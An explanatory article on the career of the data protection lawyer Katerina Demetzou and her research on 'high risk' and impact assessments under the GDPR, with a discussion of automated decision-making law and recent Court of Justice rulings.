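# Katerina Demetzou: career and work on data protection and AI law

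## Education, appointments and present position

Katerina Demetzou is a lawyer who studied in Greece and the Netherlands and has worked on data protection law and the regulation of artificial intelligence. In 2016 she began a doctoral project at Radboud University in Nijmegen on what "risk" means in European data protection law. She also worked on global privacy at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank, where she wrote about automated decision-making, the EU's AI law and data protection statutes outside Europe. By April 2025 she had left FPF and was working elsewhere.

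Demetzou has studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) more closely than any other law. It is the EU's main law on the use of personal data and has applied since May 2018. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. A data protection authority is the public body that enforces data protection law in a country. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, and much of Demetzou's research concerns what that condition requires. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025),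 a guide she co-wrote.

### Studies, traineeships and doctoral research

Demetzou received her law degree from the National and Kapodistrian University of Athens in 2012. She completed an LL.M., a postgraduate law degree, in Law and Technology at Tilburg University in 2015, according to the biography on the Future of Privacy Forum's page *Katerina Demetzou*, which is also the source for the 2012 date. The biography mentions two traineeships with regulators before her doctorate but does not give their dates.

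One was in Athens, at the Hellenic Data Protection Authority, which enforces data protection law in Greece. The other was in Brussels, at the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). The EDPS describes itself in *Human Oversight of the automated decision making process* as the EU's independent data protection authority; it oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Demetzou worked in its Policy and Consultation Unit, whose work is more political than supervision. The unit coordinates the advice that the EDPS gives EU legislators on proposals relevant to data protection, according to the biography of its head in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2023* (2023).

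She therefore learned data protection work before the GDPR applied, under the 1995 Data Protection Directive. Critics faulted that directive for responding to harm after it had occurred, according to *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2022* (2022), the programme of a Future of Privacy Forum conference where she later spoke. The GDPR addressed this with preventive tools, including the DPIA. A doctoral student starting in 2016 had a new legal instrument to study and almost no practice to draw on.

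Demetzou was a doctoral candidate at the Radboud Business Law Institute and a member of iHub, the university's interdisciplinary centre for security, privacy and data governance. Her supervisor was Mireille Hildebrandt, a professor at Radboud and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. According to Radboud University's project page, *PhD research Katerina Demetzou*, the project ran from 2016 until 2024 and had the working title "Data protection impact assessment". The final thesis was titled *Risk to a Right under the GDPR*, which suggests that her focus shifted from the assessment to the underlying concept of risk.

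Demetzou published some of this research early. *GDPR and the Concept of Risk* (Demetzou, 2018) appeared in a volume of revised papers from an international summer school on privacy and identity management, held in Vienna from 20 to 24 August 2018. A second paper, on national authorities' published lists of processing that requires a DPIA, is in the proceedings of the Annual Privacy Forum 2020, according to the bibliographic site researchr. The EU's cybersecurity agency, a department of the European Commission and a Lisbon law school organised the forum, which ran online on 22 and 23 October 2020, according to Católica Lisbon School of Law's *Annual Privacy Forum 2020* (2020). Demetzou may have presented her paper there, as authors usually do, but the entry in the proceedings doesn't prove it.

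In January 2021 she was one of thirteen panel coordinators for Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP), the field's annual Brussels conference, which was held online that year because of the pandemic. It had 85 panels and 542 speakers. The conference programme lists her affiliation as Radboud's business law centre and does not mention FPF.

### The Future of Privacy Forum

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a non-profit organisation that publishes research on privacy, trains policymakers and regulators, and brings companies, academics and officials together. Its European arm explains EU law to Americans and technology to European regulators. According to its chief executive's biography in the 2022 symposium programme, FPF has the support of an advisory board, several foundations and the chief privacy officers of more than 200 leading companies. The biography gives no sums, and the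 support evidently includes advice as well as money. The advisory board includes Microsoft's chief privacy officer, the head of international privacy at the payments company Stripe, and academics such as Kenneth Bamberger of Berkeley's law school.

FPF describes itself as an independent and neutral voice in Europe. In *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2022*, a conference report that Demetzou co-wrote (Barros Vale, Demetzou and colleagues, 2023), FPF says it is optimistic that innovation in data and technology can do social and economic good while respecting privacy. It lists advising corporations as well as policymakers among its activities. This does not show that a funder shaped any particular text of hers, but it gives some context for what she produced there. A step-by-step compliance guide is the kind of thing that corporate privacy officers need, so a reader may reasonably ask whose questions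 it was written to answer.

Her biography gives no date for her joining FPF, but she was there by 14 November 2022, when a webinar programme listed her as Policy Counsel for Global Privacy. She had the same title in the conference report of March 2023 and at CPDP that May. According to the biography, her job was to further understanding of "global trends in data protection and privacy laws around the world". The posts listed under her name there cover the two editions of the AI Act guide and Tanzania's data protection law.

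Two undated pages give later titles for Demetzou. A list of trainers from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) has her as Senior Counsel for Global Privacy, and FPF's *Staff* page has her as Affiliated Researcher. Her colleague Christina Michelakaki was still a Policy Fellow in November 2023 but is listed as a Policy Counsel on both pages, so they are probably later than that. The staff page also includes Vasileios Rovilos, who had left by April 2025. Demetzou most likely rose from Policy Counsel to Senior Counsel and then became an Affiliated Researcher, at some point between late 2023 and early 2025. FPF does not explain what the last title involved, but it normally implies a looser tie than a staff post. It is the only title that her biography now mentions.

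### Talks and panels

There are written accounts of three public appearances Demetzou made while at FPF. The earliest was a webinar on 14 November 2022, hosted by the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank. It covered the Cyber Resilience Act, then a new EU proposal to impose cybersecurity requirements on hardware and software products. The central idea was security-by-design, which requires businesses to build security into products from the design phase. ITIF's *The Costs and Benefits of Security-by-Design in the Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) lists three panellists: Demetzou, a European Commission official and a representative of an app developers' association.

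The moderator, Nuthi (2022), summarised each speaker's argument in *The Costs and Benefits of Security-By-Design in the Cyber Resilience Act*. The Commission's Raluca Stefanuc defended binding rules, saying that voluntary ones had not led companies to design for security, though she accepted that compliance might be expensive. Anna Bosch, speaking for the app developers, preferred voluntary guidance and replied that small firms already have every reason to protect their customers' trust. Demetzou spoke mainly about how the new Act would fit with the GDPR, and Nuthi reports no view from her on whether the rules should be binding.

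She thought the proposed Cyber Resilience Act was connected to the GDPR in two ways. It would give users information about a product's cybersecurity, which complemented the GDPR's duty to make people aware of risks to their rights. Security-by-design also resembled the GDPR's requirement of data protection by design and by default, which encourages techniques such as encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes). She asked policymakers to look at the gaps that each part of the supply chain faces, and warned that definitions in the Cyber Resilience Act had to be consistent with those in the GDPR and the AI Act. For example, a connected camera that recognises faces could fall under all three laws, and its maker would have trouble complying if the same word meant something different in each.

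The next day, 15 November 2022, she moderated the opening panel of the Brussels Privacy Symposium, which FPF ran jointly with the Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The theme that year was vulnerable and marginalised people, and her panel discussed who counts as vulnerable in data protection law and how the law should protect them. The programme also listed her as the leader of an afternoon discussion group on power imbalances online and offline.

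Demetzou's questions as a moderator show what she thought worth asking, though they are weak evidence of her opinions. According to Barros Vale and colleagues, she asked Malavika Raghavan, a lawyer and FPF fellow, whether data protection law is well equipped to protect vulnerable individuals. Raghavan doubted that the GDPR's fixed list of sensitive data could do it, because combining harmless pieces of data can reveal something sensitive. Quirine Eijkman of the Dutch human rights institute discussed vulnerability using the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a fraud prediction system gave people with dual nationality a higher risk score. Joanna Szumanska of the European Commission told Demetzou that the EU has no common definition of vulnerability, and thought it better to leave the definition to the member states.

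Demetzou then turned to the draft AI Act, in which Articles 5 and 7 tied vulnerability to criteria such as age, disability and imbalances of power or knowledge. She asked Kim Smouter, the director of the European Network Against Racism, whether this was comprehensive enough to deal with AI-driven discrimination. He thought it was not, because a list of criteria does not account for how disadvantages combine and leaves open who decides which people are vulnerable. She also asked whether there was a tension between the GDPR, which gives sensitive data heightened protection, and Article 10(5) of the draft AI Act, which would have let developers process such data to build systems that do not discriminate. Smouter answered that the GDPR does not forbid collecting such data, and that the AI Act should add safeguards instead of limits. On the following panel, Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights,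 a network of campaign groups, was more wary. She thought Article 10(5) appeared to contradict the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which requires controllers to use no more personal data than they need.

Alessandra Calvi, a researcher in Brussels, also used the symposium to criticise data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), which were central to Demetzou's doctorate. She valued DPIAs because they can prevent harm, but pointed out that the controller decides whether to consult the people affected and has no duty to tell them about the assessment. She wanted the GDPR to give individuals a right to force a controller to carry one out.

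Demetzou's position is clearer in her talk at CPDP on 24 May 2023, where she joined speakers from Brazil and Kenya on a panel about digital constitutionalism and data justice in the Global South. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF at CPDP 2023* (2023) reports that she described how European data protection authorities had applied the GDPR to emotion recognition systems and generative AI. She argued from these cases that debates about regulating AI should begin with how existing data protection law applies to such systems, and that new rules should address the gaps. She had made a similar argument at the Cyber Resilience Act webinar six months earlier. The accounts of both talks are short summaries by the organisation that ran the event or employed her, so they convey her conclusion better than her reasons.

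### Present position

Public pages differ on where she works. ITIF's profile, *Katerina Demetzou*, still lists her as Policy Counsel for Global Privacy at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). The only event on it is the November 2022 webinar, so it has most likely not been updated since. FPF's own post about the first edition of the AI Act guide, which links to the updated edition, also still gives her as the contact for questions.

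Two other pages outweigh these and indicate that she has left FPF. Her FPF biography puts the appointment in the past tense ("served as"), although the next sentence, probably a leftover, still describes her as working there. The stronger evidence is a note in the April 2025 guide, in which Serban and colleagues state that Demetzou and Rovilos worked on the text during their time at FPF and that nothing in it represents the views of "their current employers". She had therefore left by that month and was working for someone else. The note does not name her new employer, and neither do the FPF biography, the ITIF profile or Radboud's pages about her.

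Demetzou's doctorate continued after the job ended. Radboud's law faculty scheduled her thesis defence for 2 March 2026. The announcement lists her as A. Demetzou, presumably for Aikaterini, the formal version of Katerina, and names Hildebrandt as supervisor. The thesis, *Risk to a Right under the GDPR*, has a subtitle that identifies the risk as a violation of the right to data protection. The announcement was published before the defence, so it doesn't confirm that the defence took place or that she now holds the degree.

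## What "high risk" means in the GDPR

Demetzou's doctoral research concerns the term "high risk" in Article 35(1) of the GDPR, which determines when a controller must carry out a DPIA. The Regulation defines neither "high risk" nor "risk", although Böröcz (2016), in *Risk to the Right to the Protection of Personal Data*, counted 75 uses of the word "risk". The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

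In 2022 the Belgian authority fined two airports for inadequate DPIAs, and in 2023 the Dutch authority fined a financial services company that had not properly carried one out before processing sensitive data on a large scale. *What could possibly go wrong?* (Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi, 2025) cites both cases as signs that regulators increasingly rely on the DPIA in enforcement.

### How a controller decides

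Before the processing begins, the controller itself decides whether it must do an assessment. Under Article 35(1), which Malta's regulator, the IDPC, reproduces in *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, it considers the nature, scope, context and purposes of the planned processing, with particular attention to new technologies. This is slightly circular, because the controller has to estimate the risk to find out whether it needs an assessment whose main task is to estimate the risk. In practice the screening is a rough first look, and the law offers some shortcuts.

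Article 35(3) names three cases in which a DPIA is always compulsory. They are:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, where it leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects (a bank that scores loan applicants by algorithm, for instance);
- large-scale processing of special categories of data, such as health records, or of data about criminal convictions;
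- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area, as with a network of street cameras.

These are only examples, so a controller whose plans match none of them must still assess whether the risk is high. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, published nine criteria for this assessment. They include scoring people, processing data on a large scale, combining datasets and using data about vulnerable people. Utrecht University's *What are high-risk operations?* gives researchers the rule of thumb that a project needs a DPIA if it meets two or more of the European criteria, or even one on the Dutch authority's own list.

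The Dutch list exists because Article 35(4) requires each national authority to publish a list of the kinds of processing that need a DPIA. According to the IAPP's *What requires a DPIA?*, authorities in 22 member states sent draft lists to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party in 2018, and the EDPB gave an opinion on each. Demetzou's 2020 conference paper was about these lists. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing them with EU-wide lists prepared by the EDPB, along with a common template and method for DPIAs. The proposal would make the rules on when a DPIA is required more uniform, but it would not define high risk.

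In a DPIA, the controller rates each risk by its likelihood and severity. Under Recital 76, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, this assessment should be objective, but the Regulation prescribes no method. Nwankwo (2021), in *Towards a Transparent and Systematic Approach to Conducting Risk Assessment*, found that the regulators' guidelines leave the scope of the exercise unclear. Kloza and colleagues doubt that full objectivity is possible, since assessors know too little about the future and tend to conclude that they have already dealt with the risks. They also describe assessors who make more basic mistakes, rating severity but forgetting likelihood, or confusing an event with its consequences.

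The controller must assess the risks and whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. If a high risk remains despite protective measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority, which can ban the processing.

This leaves open what the controller is assessing the risk of. A controller can rate the likelihood and severity of a data leak, a refused loan or a breach of the GDPR itself, and get three quite different answers about the same project.

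### Demetzou's reading of the Regulation

In *GDPR and the Concept of Risk*, Demetzou looks for the meaning of risk in the GDPR's own text. According to the abstract, Demetzou examines the role that the Regulation gives to risk and the scope of the concept, and uses both as evidence of what the legislature intended. The case law of the EU's Court of Justice supports this approach. Because the GDPR does not refer to national law for the meaning of risk, the term needs a single meaning throughout the EU, drawn from its context and the Regulation's purpose, so a controller can't simply adopt a definition from an engineering standard.

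Risk mainly affects how much a controller has to do. Security measures, data protection by design, data breach notification and the DPIA all depend on it. Other parts of the GDPR apply regardless of risk, such as people's right to see the data a company holds about them.

Demetzou's 2020 chapter, "Risk to the 'Rights and Freedoms'", is about whose risk counts under the GDPR and what must be at risk. Kloza and colleagues, who also discuss this question, read the GDPR as concerned with negative consequences for people, not with a company's fines or lost reputation, which the company manages for its own sake. The rights at stake go well beyond privacy and include freedom of expression, freedom of religion and the right to a fair trial.

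She also thinks that technology affects how we should understand risk in data protection. In the abstract, she points to the complexity of the internet of things, AI and algorithms, their autonomy in behaviour, and the vast amounts of personal data they process and generate. A smart thermostat that records when people are at home produces data that did not exist before, and a system that keeps learning may use data in ways its operator didn't foresee. In both cases, an estimate of likelihood made before the processing starts is less reliable, which may be why Article 35(1) singles out new technologies.

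Demetzou's November 2019 journal article, *Data Protection Impact Assessment*, connects this problem with accountability. Its subtitle calls the DPIA a "tool for accountability" and the concept of high risk "unclarified". Accountability is the GDPR principle that a controller must comply with the data protection principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. A DPIA helps the controller demonstrate this because it records what the controller knew and why it went ahead.

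The two halves of that subtitle are in tension. The controller decides whether the risk is high enough to require a DPIA, and so whether to produce the record a regulator could later use to judge it. If the meaning of high risk is unclear, a controller that would rather not do a DPIA has plenty of room to argue that it doesn't need one. Kloza and colleagues argue that the law can require controllers only to make reasonable efforts to identify risks, not to foresee everything, but they add that regulators may review the paperwork with hindsight. Without a settled meaning of high risk, even an honest controller will find it hard to know what counts as a reasonable effort.

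According to her Future of Privacy Forum profile, her doctoral research is about the "legal qualification" of high risk. In law, qualification means deciding whether a set of facts falls under a legal concept. The term suggests that she treats high risk as a legal test, which a regulator or court could apply and correct, and not only as the result of a scoring exercise.

The subtitle of her thesis, *The Risk of Violation of the Right to Data Protection*, is more specific. It names only one of the rights and freedoms that Article 35 protects, and it describes the risk as the violation of that right, without mentioning later harm such as fraud or discrimination. The title doesn't show how she defends this view or how serious a violation must be for the risk to count as high.

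### Harm or violation: a loyalty-card example

Under the GDPR's principle of storage limitation, a controller may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. A supermarket chain that records the purchases of 200,000 loyalty-card holders, and needs two years of data to calculate discounts, would break this principle by keeping ten. This would be true even if nobody stole the data, no customer lost money, and hardly anyone noticed.

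If risk means later harm, the chain lists what could go wrong. A hacker might steal the purchase histories, or an employee might look up a neighbour and find that she has been buying pregnancy tests. The chain then rates the likelihood and severity of each event. Because the records are encrypted and few staff can open them, the likelihood is low, and for most customers the harm would be modest. The chain might reasonably conclude that the risk is not high. Deleting the old data would reduce the risk further, but so would better encryption, and this method gives no reason to prefer deletion.

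The ICO, the UK regulator, takes roughly this approach in *When do we need to do a DPIA?*, where it describes risk in terms of the potential for significant physical, material or non-material harm.

If risk means violation of the right, the chain has to assess how likely it is to hold data it no longer needs. It almost certainly will, because it plans to keep everything for ten years. Encryption does not change this, since it protects the data without shortening how long the chain keeps it. The obvious remedy is a deletion date. PANELFIT's *The notion of risk*, part of a set of guidelines for technology researchers, comes close to this view. It treats the danger as coming from the controller's own processing and puts its likelihood at 100%.

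The chain would still have to rate the severity. It could consider the number of customers, the eight unnecessary years, how much the purchases reveal and whether customers had any way of finding out. A corner shop that forgets to throw away a list of forty names breaks the same principle, but few people would call that a high risk. The violation reading therefore needs a scale of seriousness as much as the harm reading does.

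The chain may need to do a DPIA under either reading, because a company that profiles customers on this scale probably meets two of the regulators' criteria. The choice of reading matters more for what the chain looks for in the assessment and what it does afterwards. Some official guidance already covers the violation directly. The EDPS's DPIA guide for EU institutions, *Accountability on the ground Part II* (2018), includes questions on storage limitation.

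The GDPR's text gives some support to both readings. Recital 75, which Swascan's *Risk for rights and freedoms* reproduces, refers to processing that could lead to "physical, material or non-material damage", which sounds like harm. But the recital's examples include people being deprived of their rights or prevented from exercising control over their data, and the loyalty-card customers have arguably lost some control already. The Court of Justice often describes concrete consequences. In a 2021 Latvian case, for example, it found that publishing drivers' penalty points could stigmatise them.

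Kloza and colleagues argue that a risk to a right can exist without harm or damage. They distinguish this from compensation, for which the Court requires actual damage. The chain's customers could therefore face a risk that the chain should have assessed, yet have no claim to compensation when it materialised.

### Objections to "risk to a right"

Some scholars doubted from the beginning that the concepts of risk and rights should be combined. In a conference paper, Gellert, Rommetveit and van Dijk traced "risk to a right" to the Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR. They developed the criticism in a journal article, *A risk to a right?* (2016), warning that merging the two concepts could change the meaning of both in ways that are hard to predict. They also raised the possibility that the DPIA, as then designed, might itself pose a risk to the rights of privacy and data protection.

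The worry is reasonable, because a manager can accept a small risk in return for a large benefit, whereas people normally expect a court to uphold a right even when that is inconvenient. If a company may score an infringement as "low" and carry on, the right becomes one more factor to weigh against the benefits.

Demetzou's 2019 chapter supports a partial reply to the critics. If the Regulation defines risk, companies cannot simply use their risk managers' usual definition. The thesis title also links the uncertainty to whether a violation will occur, which need not weaken the right itself. But someone still has to decide what chance of a violation is tolerable, and the critics' point still applies to that decision.

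Böröcz was willing to speak of a risk to the right to data protection, which he defined as any processing, or connected activity, that might limit the right, lawfully or unlawfully. This definition is very broad because he regards data processing in general as a limitation of the right. EU law permits such limitations when they have a legal basis and are necessary and proportionate. Demetzou's title uses "violation", a narrower term than Böröcz's "limitation". A hospital that lawfully keeps patient records limits its patients' right to data protection on Böröcz's account, but does not violate it.

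His main objection, which is harder to answer, was that risks to this right have only two grades of severity, because the processing either violates the law or does not. On this view, a DPIA becomes a compliance check, and "high risk" has no real function in the evaluation. He thought the problem was worst for the right to data protection, the right named in Demetzou's title. He proposed a wider assessment covering every affected right, along with ethical and technical questions.

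The broad scope of "rights and freedoms" gives Demetzou a partial answer, since a DPIA that also considers discrimination or free expression is more than a check against the GDPR. That scope doesn't help with the right to data protection alone, where she would need violations to vary in severity. There are good grounds for thinking they do. When authorities set a fine, Article 83 of the GDPR requires them to consider the gravity and duration of the infringement and the number of people affected. If a regulator can grade a violation afterwards, a controller can at least try to grade it beforehand. Malgieri of Leiden University and his co-authors note that measuring the impact of legal violations on fundamental rights is now part of compliance under many laws. Böröcz's two grades therefore look too few, though he is right that the GDPR provides no scale for a DPIA.

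Raphaël Gellert, who had helped write the early criticism, later accepted what Böröcz feared. In *Why the GDPR Risk-Based Approach is About Compliance Risk*, Gellert (2017) argued that the risk in the GDPR is the chance that processing will fail to comply with the GDPR, and that this is "not a bad thing". In his view, violations of people's rights still matter as consequences of poor compliance, and the controller must weigh them when deciding whether to go ahead with the processing. The advantage of this reading is that the data protection principles apply in full to everyone, however small the risk.

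Demetzou appears to have rejected that position in her 2020 chapter, judging by how others cite it. Kloza and colleagues report the argument that treating risk as nothing more than non-compliance would contradict both the wording of the GDPR and the role of risk in it. Their footnote cites her chapter together with Gellert's *Understanding the notion of risk in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2018). Given what Gellert had argued a year earlier, the objection most likely comes from Demetzou, and the definition of compliance risk from Gellert.

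Article 35 refers to risk to "rights and freedoms", and its drafters could have written "risk of infringing this Regulation" if they had meant that. In addition, what a controller must do to comply often depends on how risky its processing is. If the risk were simply the chance of not complying, it would be difficult to know whether to work out the risk or the obligations first.

Even so, her thesis title seems closer to Gellert's view than the 2020 criticism suggests. The supermarket's ten-year archive breaches the GDPR and, on most views, also violates the right to data protection. But if a company handles data impeccably and only fails to keep the internal register that the GDPR requires, it has breached the Regulation, though it is not obvious that it has violated anybody's right. The more such cases there are, the further Demetzou's position is from Gellert's.

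Kloza and colleagues agree with her that compliance risk is something different, but they find "risk to a right" too narrow to cover everything that could go wrong. Data protection law protects identifiable individuals, not social groups as such or people who can't be identified from the data, and damage to an election may fall under other laws. They therefore prefer the term "negative consequences" and propose a database of them that assessors could filter by, for example, the type of person affected. They draw on earlier lists, including one by the American scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove that ranges from physical and economic harm to damaged relationships.

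Such a database would be more useful to the supermarket than an abstract definition. It might prompt staff to think about the neighbour and the pregnancy tests, which the phrase "violation of the right to data protection" probably would not. But Demetzou's 2020 chapter, judging by its subtitle, interprets the legal scope of risk under the GDPR, and the law may not oblige a controller to assess everything it would be wise to consider. The supermarket could use the database to look for problems, but it would still need a legal test to determine whether Article 35 applies.

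## Automated decision-making and privacy laws outside the EU

At FPF, Demetzou also studied automated decision-making (ADM), in which an organisation uses a computer to decide something about a person, such as whether to lend them money. This stage comes after the DPIA. The GDPR has one provision written specifically for ADM, Article 22.

In *The thin red line*, a 2023 article in *Computer Law & Security Review*, Demetzou, Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna and Sebastião Barros Vale concluded that this provision is only part of the protection people have. Where it does not apply, data protection authorities have used the rest of the GDPR against harmful ADM. Both co-authors were Demetzou's colleagues at FPF, where Zanfir-Fortuna led the work on global privacy and Barros Vale worked on EU policy.

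### What Article 22 covers

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice set out three conditions that must all hold: there must be a decision, it must be solely automated, and its effects must be serious enough. If a bank's software rejects an online loan application and nobody at the bank looks at it, Article 22 applies.

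The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU reads the word broadly. "Solely" has caused more trouble, because most organisations can have an employee formally approve an automated result. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022), in *ADM Case Law under the GDPR*, found that regulators also examine the organisation around that approval, including whether the employee has the authority and competence to change the outcome and whether training covers anything beyond the computer's recommendation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, a Portuguese case about a university's exam-monitoring software suggests that a decision may count as solely automated even when a person has the power to make the final decision, if nobody has told them when to follow the software and when to overrule it.

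A "similarly significant" effect is harder to recognise than a legal one. In cases about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, the District Court of Amsterdam considered how sensitive the data were, whether the effects were temporary or permanent, whether they changed the drivers' behaviour and how much money was at stake.

Article 22(2) allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data.

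Although the provision is worded as a "right", the CJEU held that it is a prohibition in principle. A bank that makes a forbidden decision therefore breaks the law even if the customer never objects.

### The argument of *The thin red line*

The article seems to have grown out of two earlier FPF projects. In July 2021, Demetzou, by then a Policy Fellow at FPF, spoke on a conference panel where it presented early findings on seven jurisdictions. In May 2022, her two co-authors published a survey of more than 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions and guidance documents on ADM.

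The 2023 article uses a similar method. According to an abstract in the Council of Europe's *Congratulations to the winners of Stefano Rodotà Data Protection Award 2023*, it examines how the law already applies in real cases rather than the conceptual question of what counts as ADM or AI. It starts with GDPR enforcement in Europe, then compares the general data protection laws of Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, China and South Africa. The article won the award for best academic article, which Demetzou and Barros Vale collected in Strasbourg on 16 June 2023. Demetzou was Senior Counsel by then, earlier than the undated staff lists suggest.

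The 2022 survey includes several cases of the kind the argument relies on. Schools in France and Sweden wanted to use live facial recognition to control entry or record attendance. Recognising a pupil at the gate is not obviously a significant decision about her. Courts and authorities found the practice unlawful without asking whether Article 22 applied, according to an extract from the survey in ComplexDiscovery's *Serving Mankind?*. The schools had no lawful ground for processing the pupils' facial data, and the processing was neither necessary nor proportionate. Consent could not provide a lawful ground because pupils are hardly free to refuse their school.

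In a Hungarian case from February 2022, a bank ran recordings of customers' calls through an AI system that was supposed to detect their emotions, and prioritised the most upset customers for a call back. The data protection authority concluded that the system made no direct decisions, so it did not pursue the case under Article 22. It still fined the bank more than €650,000 for other breaches, including unlawful processing, poor transparency and ignoring customers' right to object, and gave it 60 days to comply.

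The outcomes of the cases about drivers could depend on small differences in the facts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *At the intersection of AI and Data Protection law* recounts that the Amsterdam court found Uber's matching of drivers with passengers fully automated, but decided that it did not affect drivers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The court also found that Article 22 did not cover Uber's deactivation of accounts for suspected fraud, because a human made the final decision. Ola's automatic deductions from the pay of drivers it accused of misconduct met all the conditions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about several of the Uber deactivations, finding the human involvement little more than symbolic.

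These cases support the claim that the GDPR matters outside Article 22, but they don't show that people are equally well protected there. FPF acknowledges in its own post on the AI Act that, outside Article 22, a controller has no obligation to provide human intervention or a way to contest the decision. The general rules are good at stopping processing that should not have happened, but they do less for someone who got a bad decision from lawful processing. For example, a housing association might use software to rank applicants and have a trained employee review the ranking properly before choosing. If the data are accurate and the processing is lawful and fair, an applicant who thinks the choice was wrong can ask for her data, but she can't use Article 22 to demand that somebody reconsider.

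The approach also has a built-in limit, because data protection law covers only personal data. An AI system that uses no personal data can still affect a neighbourhood or a group of workers, and FPF suggested in its post that the AI Act could provide redress in such cases.

The comparison of six countries outside Europe supports a similar conclusion to the European cases. Only Colombia has no specific provision on automated decision-making, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Paper, “The Thin Red Line …,” Receives the Council of Europe’s*. But all six countries' laws cover automated processing in general, whether or not a human takes part, and have strong transparency and fairness requirements.

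Brazil's law may go further than the GDPR. At the 2021 panel, FPF described Article 20 of that law as covering decisions about people that are solely automated and "affect their interests", which sounds like a lower bar than a significant effect. The article also gives people the right to an explanation and to request a review. Laura Schertel Mendes, a Brazilian law professor, said on the same panel that it was still unclear whether a human had to do the review, so the review could also be automated.

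This half of the article is probably weaker evidence than the European half. The authors chose countries whose laws the GDPR or its 1995 predecessor had visibly inspired, so the resemblance is not very surprising. The abstract also describes the comparison of these laws as "brief", whereas for Europe there is a record of how authorities and courts applied theirs. The broad definition in Mexico's statute, for example, shows that a regulator could act against an unfair algorithm, but not whether any regulator has done so.

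### What the EU's Court of Justice decided later

Five months after the article appeared, the CJEU decided the SCHUFA case, named after a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

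The CJEU held that calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. According to the German court that referred the dispute, banks almost always refused a loan if the score was too low. Treating the score as only preparation would have left applicants without an explanation. SCHUFA could have refused to give one because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

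The SCHUFA ruling weakens one premise of the 2023 article, that Article 22 has a high threshold many systems do not meet. FPF had observed in an earlier post that courts and authorities generally did not treat predictions and recommendations as fully automated decisions. After the ruling, a prediction can count as one if someone else relies on it heavily enough. Some cases that once depended on the GDPR's general rules now fall under Article 22, which gives people more rights.

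The CJEU did, however, agree with the paper's central point that even when national law authorises an automated decision, the processing must also comply with the principles in Article 5 and have a lawful basis under Article 6. A member state can't pass a law on credit scoring that sets these requirements aside.

The CJEU did not say in its judgment how heavily the third party must rely on the score. A bank that rejects nearly everyone below a certain score clearly relies on it enough, but the answer may be less clear for a landlord who also considers references, income and an interview.

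The second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, arose when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet had made the assessment but failed to explain the logic behind it. A Vienna court asked the CJEU in February 2022 what the company had to disclose, and Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna listed the question as unresolved that May.

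On 27 February 2025, the CJEU answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. It may help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for instance that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

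This supports the authors' emphasis on transparency, and it gives the customer something she can use. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm, but must explain*, a Swiss legal commentary, predicts that the ruling will also influence the AI Act's separate right to an explanation. But the CJEU was interpreting a right of access that the GDPR ties to decisions under Article 22. The provision requires this information "at least in those cases", and the 2022 survey found that authorities and courts mostly read that as meaning only those cases. Austria's authority was an exception and ordered a company to explain a marketing score. If the majority is right, a person now loses more by falling outside Article 22, because the right to an explanation is stronger than anyone could be sure of in 2023. The CJEU's press release does not address whether that right applies outside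 Article 22.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal, which would also replace the national DPIA lists, would rewrite Article 22. The new text would state when an organisation may make certain automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would remain, but an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A customer could no longer argue, as she can now, that an online lender with a staff of loan officers has no need to automate its refusals.

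Some businesses welcomed this as a clarification, while campaigners thought it weakened the law. The member states have so far been unenthusiastic. *The Digital Omnibus*, a 2026 article from European Digital Rights (EDRi), reported that a draft of the first compromise text discussed among governments no longer included the change to Article 22. The Council of the EU, which represents those governments, had a second compromise text ready for a meeting on 24 April 2026. These texts are steps towards a negotiating position, and the European Parliament must also agree before anything becomes law.

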